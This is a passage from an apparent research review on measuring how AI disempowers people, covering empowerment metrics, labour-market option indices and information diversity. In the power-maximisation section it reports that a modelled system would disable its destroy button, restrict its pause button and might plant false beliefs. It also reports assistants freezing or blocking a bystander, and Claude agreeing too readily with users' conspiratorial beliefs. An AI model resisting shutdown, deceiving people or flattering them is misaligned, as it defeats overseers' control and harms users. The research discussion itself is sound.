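The electorate as a group would have lost a great deal of power. Before the change, its members could have made either party win by voting together, which is one bit of power. After the change, they would have 1 − ζ bits, or −1 if ζ is 2. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define a group's power by the goals its members can attain together, and build P from that. This seems essential for measuring influence over institutions.

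The last formula combines P over time and across possible futures:

L = −log₂ of the average of (Σ γᵣ^*t* × 2^(−η × P*ₜ*))^ρ

P*ₜ* is the population's power *t* steps from now, and we average over possible futures. If η is positive, L is higher when power is steady. For instance, if we ignore discounting and set η and ρ to 1, L is 0 when P is 1 in each of two periods, and −0.32 when P is 0 in the first period and 2 in the second.

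The whole calculation uses six parameters:

| Parameter | Effect of a higher value | Value in the 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| γ (the person's discount factor) | Goals that take longer to attain count for more | 0.99 |
| ζ | Certain goals count for more than uncertain ones | 2 |
| ξ | The least powerful people have more priority | 1 |
| γᵣ (the AI system's discount factor) | Future power counts for more | 0.99 |
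| η | Steady power ranks above power that rises and falls | 1.1 |
| ρ | Uncertainty about future power lowers the score | No separate parameter |

Heitzig and Potham call most of these parameters normative. A reported fall of half a bit in human power would reflect all six choices as well as any change in the world. It would be more informative to repeat the calculation over a range of parameter values and claim a loss only if measured power fell in every case.

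### Assistants trained to empower people

Heitzig and Potham tested their 2025 version in a gridworld, a simulated floor plan made of squares, where a human was behind a locked door that only a robot could open. The robot did not know which square the human wanted to reach, so it treated every open square as a possible goal and learned by trial and error to increase the human's power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that a system can learn a helpful sequence of actions without knowing what someone wants. The experiment could not test how the formula trades one person's power against another's, because it included only one human.

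In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that an assistant trained to help one person can disempower another. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. They measured the bystander's empowerment three steps ahead and compared it with the level expected if the assistant had acted at random. Each row of the table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment across 100 randomly generated layouts.

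| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants caused these losses in several ways. Some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it. Others built a narrow passage and blocked it. When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, the version that inferred the user's goal did so every time the bystander tried to move near the user. The version that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because its estimate of the user's future already assumed that the bystander moved at random. This assistant, the most capable, was therefore the most harmful when it inferred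 the user's goal and the least harmful when it maximised empowerment.

Some of the losses depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes have moved the box. If the baseline were no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing.

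Yang and colleagues' experiment also departs from Klyubin's definition by calculating mutual information from how people behave in the model, rather than taking the maximum over all the ways they could behave. An action that someone never takes therefore adds nothing to her measured empowerment. This is a reasonable way to measure the influence people exercise, but it would miss the loss of an option that Ana values and has never used.

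The obvious remedy is to include the bystander in the objective. In a preliminary test on 110 layouts, an assistant trained only for the user disempowered the bystander in 106. When Yang and colleagues trained it to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment increased in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues gave both people equal weight, and note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

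Even with a single person, maximising measured power can produce behaviour she might not welcome. Heitzig and Potham predict mathematically that their system would ask someone who makes mistakes 10% of the time to confirm an irreversible order once before obeying it. It would also resist being destroyed, because the people it helps would permanently lose that help. In one of their calculations, a person has 90 bits of power alone and 100 with the system's assistance. The system disabled its destroy button unless the risk of destruction was negligible, and it kept its pause button working only if the chance of a press at each step was below about one in eleven. They also expect that the system might give people false beliefs about each other if this helped those people attain their goals.

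In the destroy button calculation, the more the person relies on the system, the more power she loses without it, and the stronger the system's reason to prevent her from switching it off. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment would see her inability to remove the system as a loss of control, even though her measured power is higher while it is running. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might break down or become corrupted at any time, which would give it a reason not to let people depend on it too much.

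### Applying the measures outside small models

The people in these experiments were all simulated and followed fixed rules. Yang and colleagues note that a real bystander might adapt after an assistant had blocked her a few times, and that real settings are continuous and only partly visible to the people in them. Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large environments where safety matters, and for independent attempts to find faults in their approach. They particularly worry that a system that calculates human power from its own world model could end up with a model biased toward overstating what people can do, and so report that people have more power than they do.

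For a real economy, we would also need to predict what people would do if they had different goals. To calculate Ana's capability for opening a restaurant, we would have to know how well she would go about it, though she may never have tried.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a statistic that avoids this by using records of how people interact with a deployed AI system. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often the same events would satisfy a goal picked at random from the list. Suppose there are four goals and people attain the one they pursue 80% of the time. If an average interaction satisfies only one of the four, the second rate is 25%, and the statistic is 0.96 bits out of a possible 2. If an average interaction satisfies 3.2 of the four, the second rate is also 80%, and the statistic is zero. Unlike Heitzig and Potham's capabilities, the statistic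 therefore distinguishes people who get what they pursue from people who would have got it anyway.

The paper recommends the statistic for monitoring but warns against training a system to increase it. A high value is not always good, because the statistic is also positive when people attain their goals less often than chance would predict. Its accuracy also depends on the labels that record which goal each person was pursuing. The statistic can also miss gradual disempowerment, because people stop pursuing goals they no longer expect to attain. If Ana gives up looking for novels to translate, her failures disappear from the records, and her success rate could rise while her options shrink.

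## Measuring the loss of options in work

Governments record in detail what people earn and which jobs they hold, but seldom which jobs they could have had instead. Suppose Ana and Ben each earn 35,000 a year as teachers. Ana could move to another school or translate contracts for about the same money. Ben's town has only one school, and he has no other qualification. They look identical in a survey of earnings, and the survey would show no change if Ana's alternatives disappeared. People who stop looking for a job they no longer expect to find are also hard to see in work statistics.

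Economists call the jobs a worker could take instead of her current one her outside options, and study them mainly because they affect pay. An employer has to offer a worker with good outside options enough to keep her, and has less reason to worry about losing a worker with poor ones. Caldwell and Harmon tested this with Danish records in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*. People often hear about jobs from former colleagues, so Caldwell and Harmon looked at what happened when the firms employing those colleagues wanted more staff. Some workers moved, and others stayed and earned more, which shows that an option can raise a worker's pay even if she never takes it.

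### The outside options index

Nobody can observe all the jobs a worker might have had. Caldwell and Danieli (2024), in *Outside Options in the Labour Market*, infer them from the jobs that similar people hold. If people with similar training in the same area work in many kinds of job, the worker could probably do many of those jobs too. If nearly all of them do the same job, the alternatives are probably worse or out of reach.

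With a finite list of job types, we can write their outside options index as

OOI(*i*) = −Σ P(*j* | *i*) × log [P(*j* | *i*) / P(*j*)]

Here P(*j* | *i*) is the probability that a worker like *i* holds a job of type *j*, and P(*j*) is that type's share of all jobs. The index is zero if workers like *i* are spread across job types in proportion to those shares, and becomes more negative as they concentrate in fewer types.

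Suppose there are 12 equally common types of job, and translators work in three of them in equal numbers. Their index is log(3/12) = −1.39, using natural logarithms. We can read this as access to a quarter of the market. If 80% of translators worked in one of the three types and 10% in each of the others, the index would be −1.85, the same as for an even spread over about 1.9 types.

Caldwell and Danieli estimated the probabilities from German administrative records by comparing actual pairs of workers and jobs with random pairs. A pairing that occurs much more often than it would by chance suits both worker and employer. To infer workers' options from these patterns, they adapted economic models of marriage, in which each person's prospects depend on what everyone else is looking for. The resulting index reflects skills, preferences and the cost of commuting.

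Caldwell and Danieli found that differences in outside options explained 20% of the gap in earnings between men and women. They attribute most of the difference in options to the implicit cost of commuting. A job an hour away is a poor alternative for someone who has to collect a child at four, even if she could do the work as well as anyone.

The index is better for comparing workers at one date than for making comparisons over time. Suppose AI eliminates six of the 12 job types in the example above, and translators now work in equal numbers in three of the remaining six. Their index rises from −1.39 to log(3/6) = −0.69, because they have access to half the market instead of a quarter. But they still work in only three types of job, and the market offers half as many types as before. Anyone using the index to study gradual disempowerment would have to keep the original list of jobs as the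 reference.

The index also gives a complete ranking. If the jobs involved are all equally common, it does not change when translators go from being spread evenly over literature, contracts and teaching to being spread evenly over teaching, editing and agencies. Counting Ana's occupations gave the same answer. The index is based on where people already work, so it cannot detect a new kind of job that Ana could do but nobody like her has tried.

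### Mobility and the capacity to adapt

Another approach is to follow people from one occupation to the next. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2021), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, used the CVs of about 16 million American workers to estimate how often people in each occupation move into each of the others. They then valued the alternatives to occupation *o* in city *k* as

Σ π(*o* → *p*) × r(*p*, *k*) × w(*p*, *k*), over every other occupation *p*

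where π(*o* → *p*) is the share of job-changers from *o* who move into *p*, r is how common *p* is in the city compared with the country as a whole, and w is its average local wage. If 30% of translators who change jobs become teachers on 35,000 and 10% run agencies on 60,000, and both occupations are as common locally as nationally, the index is 10,500 + 6,000 = 16,500. In a city with half the usual share of teachers, it is 11,250.

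Schubert and colleagues found that workers earn less where a few employers dominate, and that the effect is larger in occupations people rarely leave. But they weight other occupations by how often workers moved into them in the past, and those options may since have disappeared. We learn little about translators' options today from those who became copywriters ten years ago if AI now writes the copy. A high rate of movement can also have opposite causes. Translators may be moving into editing because they like it, or because nobody will pay them to do anything else.

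Changing occupation also takes money and time. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first* describes work by Manning and Aguirre (2026) on which groups could adapt if they lost their jobs to AI. Their index of adaptive capacity covers workers' savings, age, how well their skills transfer, and how dense their local labour market is. Of 37.1 million American workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. About 6.1 million were in occupations with high exposure and low capacity to adapt, many of them clerical.

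The index is useful because it separates the threat to a job from the worker's own position. A software developer with savings may be better placed than a secretary whose job is no more exposed. But the index describes the average worker in an occupation, and it measures resources that can help people gain options, not the options themselves. Ana's savings would help her open an agency if agencies could find clients.

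### Evidence from 2026

The largest recent American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records to follow firms that employed between 3.5 and 5 million people each month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the other three (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

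Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. The gap for young workers came from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving, and it appeared in employment rather than base pay, so a study of only the earnings of people in work would have missed it. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly used it to complement their own work.

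Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. When they compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from about 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller gap could mean something else is hurting young graduates, or that AI affects graduates' jobs most. The gap is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys.

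The difference between keeping a job and finding one is clearer in French data. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) examines permanent contracts in more than 1,500 occupations. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that between November 2022 and March 2026, hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed. This amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations, which include translators and interpreters. The gap narrows with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

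Fewer young people also left permanent jobs, with departures down 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least. Firms that reported heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Headcount can therefore stay stable while workers lose options. For example, a young translator who stays in her job because no one else is hiring is still employed, but she has fewer jobs she could move to.

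Canadian evidence is less clear. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was to blame for a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (November 2026). Head Topics, reporting on the same study, said that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. This alone does not settle whether AI had an effect. Hiring also fell in the least exposed occupations in France, but it fell further in the others, and that difference is the evidence for an effect of AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment had generally grown up to December 2025, whatever the occupation's exposure to AI.

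All these studies measure outcomes: how many people employers hired or employed. Hiring is closer to a measure of options than employment is, but it depends on applicants as well as employers. If half as many graduates wanted to be translators, firms might hire fewer translators without turning anyone away. Economists at the Bank of Canada come closer to observing options. They found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had become less likely to find work relative to those in less exposed ones, while rates of losing or leaving a job stayed about equal. A job-finding rate measures how often people without work find it, but not which jobs they wanted.

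Researchers could also ask people about their prospects. Suppose most graduate students in mathematics said that their chance of an academic career had fallen. Their answers would show what they expect, but they could be wrong, since universities might not have cut any posts.

Expectations still matter because people choose careers before they know what jobs there will be. A mathematics student who expects no posts in the field may take a job at a bank. If many do, later statistics will show fewer young mathematicians, and it will be hard to tell whether the number of posts or the number of applicants fell first. Surveys of expectations are most useful when researchers repeat them and compare the answers with later vacancies.

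### Labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues proposed labour's share of GDP as one indicator. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, down from a peak around 1970. Kulveit and colleagues' figure of about 60% is higher partly because measures like theirs usually add an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

Workers who can easily leave, or whom a firm cannot easily replace, can insist on a larger share of what the firm produces. If workers' overall share falls for years, they may be losing this bargaining power. The evidence is indirect, though, because the share also falls when firms with high profits and few staff grow faster than the rest.

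The inference from bargaining power to option sets is much weaker. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 50. Output then doubles to 200 and pay rises to 60. Labour's share falls from 50% to 30%, even though every worker can still do the same jobs as before, for more money. In another economy, labour's share could stay the same even if half the occupations disappeared and everyone moved into the rest at the old wages.

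The American measure of the labour share can rise even when a worker loses an option she values. Ana's income from translating novels as a freelance is not employee pay. If publishers stop commissioning her and she takes a salaried teaching post instead, the measure rises slightly, although she has lost the work she preferred. A falling labour share is good evidence for relative disempowerment, which concerns who directs the economy's resources. A proposed measure of AI's share of GDP would provide the same kind of evidence. We need other data to find out what individual workers can do.

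### Exits that not everyone can take

Each member of a group can be free to do something that the group as a whole is not free to do. The philosopher G. A. Cohen illustrated this in *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983) with the example of ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Any of them could pick it up, open the door and leave, but the door lets only one person through and then locks for good. As it happens, nobody tries. Each of the ten is free to leave, since nothing would stop whoever went for the key. Yet each has this freedom only because the others are not using theirs, and the ten of them together are not free to leave. Cohen called this collective unfreedom.

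He was thinking of workers who could escape wage labour by opening a small shop. Some did, so it was hard to say that any particular worker had no way out, but there was room for only a limited number of shops.

The same is true of displaced translators. Suppose 100 of them, all qualified to teach, edit or run an agency, live in a region with 20 teaching posts, 30 editing posts and enough clients for 10 agencies. An official who interviews them one at a time could truthfully record the set {T, E, G} for each, for a total of 300 options, but at most 60 of them can work in these occupations at once.

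We can make this mistake when we use measures of outside options and adaptability to predict what would happen if AI displaced a whole occupation. Past moves show how easily a few translators could become teachers while most kept translating. The 26.5 million exposed workers with good capacity to adapt might manage well if they lost their jobs a few at a time, but much less well if they all applied for the same vacancies in the same year.

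One can object that an economy, unlike a locked room, can gain new exits. If many translators look for other work, firms may create jobs for them, though perhaps at lower pay, and some translators will start businesses that employ others. How far individual measures overstate freedom therefore depends on how quickly new openings appear. Collective unfreedom also doesn't always matter. Nobody minds that we can't all see the same dentist at nine o'clock, for example, but it does matter when many people are likely to need the exit at the same time.

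One person's options can depend on what others choose, so we can describe a group's options as the possible arrangements of its members across jobs. Suppose a group of translators could move into teaching, and teaching posts in their region fall from 20 to 5. Any one translator could still become a teacher if few others applied, so a list of individual option sets would not change. But arrangements with more than five teachers are no longer possible. The group's new option set lies inside its old one, so set inclusion can rank the two.

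### Losses and unranked exchanges

Effective freedom, which ranks two sets only when all the preference orderings a person might have agree, gives these verdicts on common changes in work:

| Change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A job disappears and nothing replaces it | Loss if she might have preferred that job to all the others |
| She keeps her job but can no longer move to another | Loss if she might come to want the move |
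| The same jobs remain, all at lower pay | Loss, if she would always rather have more pay for the same work |
| Editing replaces translation | Loss if she would always prefer translation; unranked if she might prefer either |
| {L, C, T} becomes {T, E, G} | Unranked with Ana's craft and income orderings |
| Output grows, but jobs and pay stay the same | No change in her occupations or pay |
| Posts become scarcer, but she could still get one if few others applied | No change in her individual set; possible loss for the group |

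The evidence from 2026 is mostly about the chance of getting a job rather than jobs disappearing completely. We can compare these chances one occupation at a time, as we did with Heitzig and Potham's capabilities. If a young person's chance of getting a job has not improved in any occupation, and has fallen in at least one she might want, she has lost out whatever her preferences.

By this test, the French figures support a stronger conclusion than the American employment figures. Young people's permanent hires fell in both the most and the least exposed French occupations. If their chances of being hired fell too, they lost options in both groups. In the United States, young people's employment fell in exposed occupations and rose in the others. Someone who would be happy in a less exposed occupation may have gained, so on those figures the change is an unranked exchange. But American hiring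 rates, which are a better guide to a job seeker's chances, fell at all levels of exposure after 2022, so by that measure young Americans also lost options.

These comparisons use 2022 as the baseline. To isolate the effect of AI, we could assume that without it, exposed occupations would have followed the same path as less exposed ones. Young people in both countries would then have lost chances in exposed occupations, with no offsetting gains. This is a strong assumption because trends already differed before ChatGPT, and it ignores any jobs in less exposed occupations that exist because of AI.

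Grouping occupations by exposure can also make a change look easier to rank than it is. Hiring might have fallen in the exposed group but risen in one new occupation within it, such as running an AI-assisted translation agency. Someone who might want that occupation above all others would have lost some options and gained another, so their old and new option sets could not be ranked. To distinguish such an exchange from a simple loss, researchers would need figures for individual occupations, including new ones, and would have to ask young people which of them they would consider.

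## Measuring the loss of options in information

Asking people which occupations they would consider works only for occupations they have heard of. Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant what a translator could do next, and it suggests teaching and editing but not running an agency. Her option set is still {T, E, G}, but she will choose as though it were {T, E}. The assistant might instead mention all three and convince her that only running an agency is worth her time. She then knows all her options but ranks them differently.

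A loss of options in information can mean that less content exists, that people come across less of it, or that they become less able to judge for themselves. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a country could publish more than ever while most people read the same few summaries, and someone who reads only one newspaper may still judge it well.

Content can be lost at several points before it reaches a reader. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), a study of journalists, distinguishes the sources that exist, those an AI system can retrieve, those it presents and those the journalist uses. Interviews and local knowledge that nobody has put online are lost at retrieval. The study found that AI can lead journalists to sources outside their usual routines, but that its answers can look complete and accurate even when important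 sources are missing.

### The effective number of sources

The simplest measure of range is a count of sources, but a source that hardly anyone reads adds little to what people come across. Ecologists have the same problem with rare species, and many of them use Hill numbers, which take account of each species' share of the total. If p(*i*) is the share of attention that source *i* receives, the most common version is

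*D* = exp(−Σ p(*i*) × ln p(*i*))

The Shannon entropy of the sources' shares of attention is minus the sum of each share times its natural logarithm. The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of sources, meaning the number of equally popular sources that would have the same entropy. Four sources with a quarter of the attention each have an effective number of 4. If one source has 91% of the attention and nine others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.50 and the effective number is about 1.65.

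This is one member of a family. For any other order *q*, the Hill number is

*D*(*q*) = (Σ p(*i*)^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

A higher *q* gives less weight to rare sources.

| Hill number | Four equal sources | Ten unequal sources |
|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0 (plain count) | 4 | 10 |
| *q* = 1 (exponential of entropy) | 4 | 1.65 |
| *q* = 2 | 4 | 1.21 |

If the first situation changes into the second, the count rises but the effective number falls. The ten sources rank higher when *q* is below about 0.43 and lower when it is above that. Unless we have a reason to choose one index, we cannot rank the two situations.

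Hill numbers describe how people distribute their attention, not what options they have. If the ten sources include the original four, a reader can still divide her time equally among those four, so by set inclusion she has lost nothing. The effective number is 1.65 whether readers moved to one source because it is the best or because a search engine started showing it first and ranking the others far below it. In the second case, many readers may no longer know that the others exist. The effective number also doesn't account for how similar the sources are, which we could correct by counting their attributes.

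The result can also differ between individuals and the public. For example, 100 readers might each follow a different topic until an AI service gives them all the same three topics in equal amounts. Each reader's effective number of topics then rises from 1 to 3, while the number across all readers falls from 100 to 3.

### Do AI systems all give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave language models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They converted the responses into numerical form and calculated how similar they were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.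 When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most responses compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time request with 15 newer models and collected 750 responses. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, but they contained 37 different comparisons, with an effective number of 6.23. Much of this variety came from responses that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86. So even here the result depends on whether a list of metaphors counts as one answer or several.

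They object mainly to the comparison with responses to unrelated requests. Those responses have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extreme, although Jiang and colleagues describe the 0.11 only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of responses that used different ideas to answer the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all pairs answering the same request were above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some of the sameness is therefore real, but less than the original comparison suggests. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study included a human baseline.

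Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the request made the most common idea less dominant. Its share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35% when they asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but this change was not statistically significant. Some of the missing variety is therefore available to people who know how to ask for it, but most people will see only the default responses.

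Other experiments include people. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors alone, with ideas from an AI system, or with AI polishing their own ideas. Starting from AI ideas generally improved the ratings of individual writers' work but made the metaphors less varied as a group. Polishing preserved the variety. When AI simulated diverse writers, every collection of metaphors it produced was less varied than every human collection. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) likewise found that product ideas from AI were better on average but more alike.

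An individual writer may therefore gain a better option while the group loses variety, though this loss is not inevitable. A 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser found that stories written with AI ideas were more similar to each other. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from varied AI characters and found no significant increase in similarity, but it had only 97 stories, compared with 293 in the original. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), mixed groups of people and AI agents found good solutions faster than groups of only people or only AI agents.

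### Knowledge collapse

Similar accounts of the world could matter more than similar metaphors. The economist Andrew Peterson calls it "knowledge collapse" when people come to rely on AI for knowledge and so encounter an ever narrower part of it. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, looked for signs of this by giving 27 AI models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics. They broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of distinct claims on each topic.

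The diversity of claims had mostly increased since late 2022, with the Qwen family as the main exception. This is evidence against a collapse already under way. But even GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged an effective 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 in the top 40 Google results. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results were a smaller sample of what a search could find. Letting a model consult web pages before answering increased diversity considerably. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

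The loss was uneven. For topics specific to eight countries other than the United States, Wright and colleagues compared the models' claims with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The English version was significantly better represented in five of the countries, and the local version in none. A student who asks in English about a Russian historical event is therefore likely to get English speakers' account of it.

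A higher diversity score is not always an improvement, because a false claim raises it as much as a true one. Wright and colleagues recommend considering diversity alongside accuracy and relevance. The study also measures the range of information people could get from a model by asking about a topic in many ways, but most people ask once and would not read 200 answers about the Berlin Wall.

### What readers come across

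The strongest evidence that AI can widen what people see comes from a randomised experiment at the *Washington Post*. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's website in October and November 2024. One group saw ordinary search results, and the other saw the same kind of results below an AI answer that cited up to five articles.

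The average reader's effective number of topics, counting both articles opened and AI answers seen, rose from 4.58 to 5.55. For each group as a whole, the effective number was 44.4 out of 58 topics without AI answers and 46.4 with them. Readers also had more in common, because they consumed 69% more content on the most widely read topics. AI answers therefore broadened what individuals saw without dividing the audience or narrowing the range of topics it followed.

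This result depends on counting the answers. If we count only opened articles, the concentration of an individual reader's topics did not change significantly. The website recorded that it had displayed an answer, but not whether anyone read it. All the articles came from one publisher, so the experiment could not detect a loss of publishers.

There are signs of such a loss on the open web. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries. AI results linked more often than traditional results to the 1,000 most visited websites and less often to obscure ones. Their text was also less varied in every category of query. Aral and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center analysis of American searches, in which Google users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of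 visits without one. The difference may partly reflect what people were searching for. If AI summaries do keep readers away from websites, some small publishers could close, and content that people currently overlook would cease to exist.

The sources a person sees also depend on which AI system they use. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that the same query could produce very different sets of sources. Someone who always uses one system might therefore see a narrow range of sources even if the public, using several systems, sees a wider one.

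These findings are compatible, because a reader can come across more topics from fewer publishers. If we treat topics and publishers as separate dimensions, we can't rank the options before and after such a change. The change helps someone who wants to know a little about many things but hurts someone who wants to check one story against several accounts.

### Forming a judgement of one's own

A wide range of sources is of little use to someone who accepts whatever an assistant tells her. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations, found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The study also found moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1%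 of those about software.

The assistant usually agreed too readily with what users already believed, for example that colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them, rather than inventing claims itself, and users built on its agreement. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because people who later regret a decision may never return to tell the assistant. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, signs of disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

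The study mainly measures potential because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values. When a user asks for a complete breakup message, researchers who see only that conversation often cannot tell whether she is surrendering the decision or saving time on one she has already made.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assistants instead of the users. They defined human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their actions, and chose six kinds of behaviour that should support it. An AI model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and another graded each reply by deducting points from ten. For example, if a student asked for guidance without the answer, an assistant that gave the answer lost seven points. The table shows the average scores of 25 models, the newest released in 2025.

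| Behaviour | What a high-scoring assistant does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Helps a user act on unusual values | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a user's factual mistake | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Helps a student work out the answer | 34% |
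| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to act as a partner or professional | 33% |

Ranking the developers overall requires weighting the behaviours. Anthropic's models averaged 60% on deferring important decisions and 25% on avoiding value manipulation, while Meta's averaged 30% and 56%. If both behaviours matter but we do not know their relative importance, these results are incomparable. Newer models did not always score higher. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94% on maintaining social boundaries, and the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 13%.

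Some of the tests depend on answers to disputed questions. An assistant that refuses to be a user's companion may protect the user from dependence, but it also removes an option the user asked for. When 468 people graded a sample of the replies, they often disagreed. The AI grader's scores matched their average more closely than a typical person's scores matched the others'. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the concept is contested and discourage using the benchmark as a ranking.

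The tests also consist of single messages in English, and they measure only the assistant's behaviour and leave out its effect on the person. To find out whether people lose the ability to judge for themselves, researchers could randomly assign them to different assistants for several months and then have them assess unfamiliar claims without help. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend randomised trials of this general kind.

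### When preferences adapt

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain what are now called adaptive preferences. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes the typical case as people scaling back their desires to fit what they can probably get. Elster argued that such preferences are not autonomous, because they result from a process that people neither control nor notice. He distinguished them from the preferences of someone who deliberately learns to want less.

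Sen's warning that people can stop desiring what they cannot have is also a reason not to measure the loss by satisfaction, since these people would report that little was wrong. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this as a common reason for not equating wellbeing with happiness.

A loss of options is harder to measure in information than in work. When publishers stop hiring, Ana's options change, and her preferences may or may not change with them. An assistant she consults every day can influence both which options she notices and how she ranks them, so it can change the preferences we use to judge the change in her options.

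Suppose that Ana has only her craft ordering, L, T, C, E, G, when her options change from {L, C, T} to {T, E, G}. She has lost, because her best option used to be literature and is now teaching. Over the next year, an assistant persuades her to judge occupations by income, and she adopts the ordering G, C, L, E, T. By this ordering she has gained, because her best option used to be contracts and is now an agency. Nothing about her occupations changed during that year, but a survey at the end of it would record that she was satisfied and considered her options better than before.

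Approval ratings have the same weakness, because people can complain about a distortion only if they notice it. In the Claude study, conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief received higher approval than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values, and many of those users said they regretted it.

### Informed, earlier and fixed preferences

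One remedy is to use the preferences Ana would have if she knew the relevant facts. This works well when her ranking depends on a mistake. If she puts the agency first only because an assistant exaggerated what agencies earn, we can correct the figure and ask her again. But preferences can also change without any false belief. Some of the imaginary users in *HumanAgencyBench* care more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money. An assistant could talk them out of it without telling them anything untrue, and better information would not reverse the change. Someone also has to decide which facts are relevant. If the same few AI systems supply them, informed preferences will have the same gaps as those systems.

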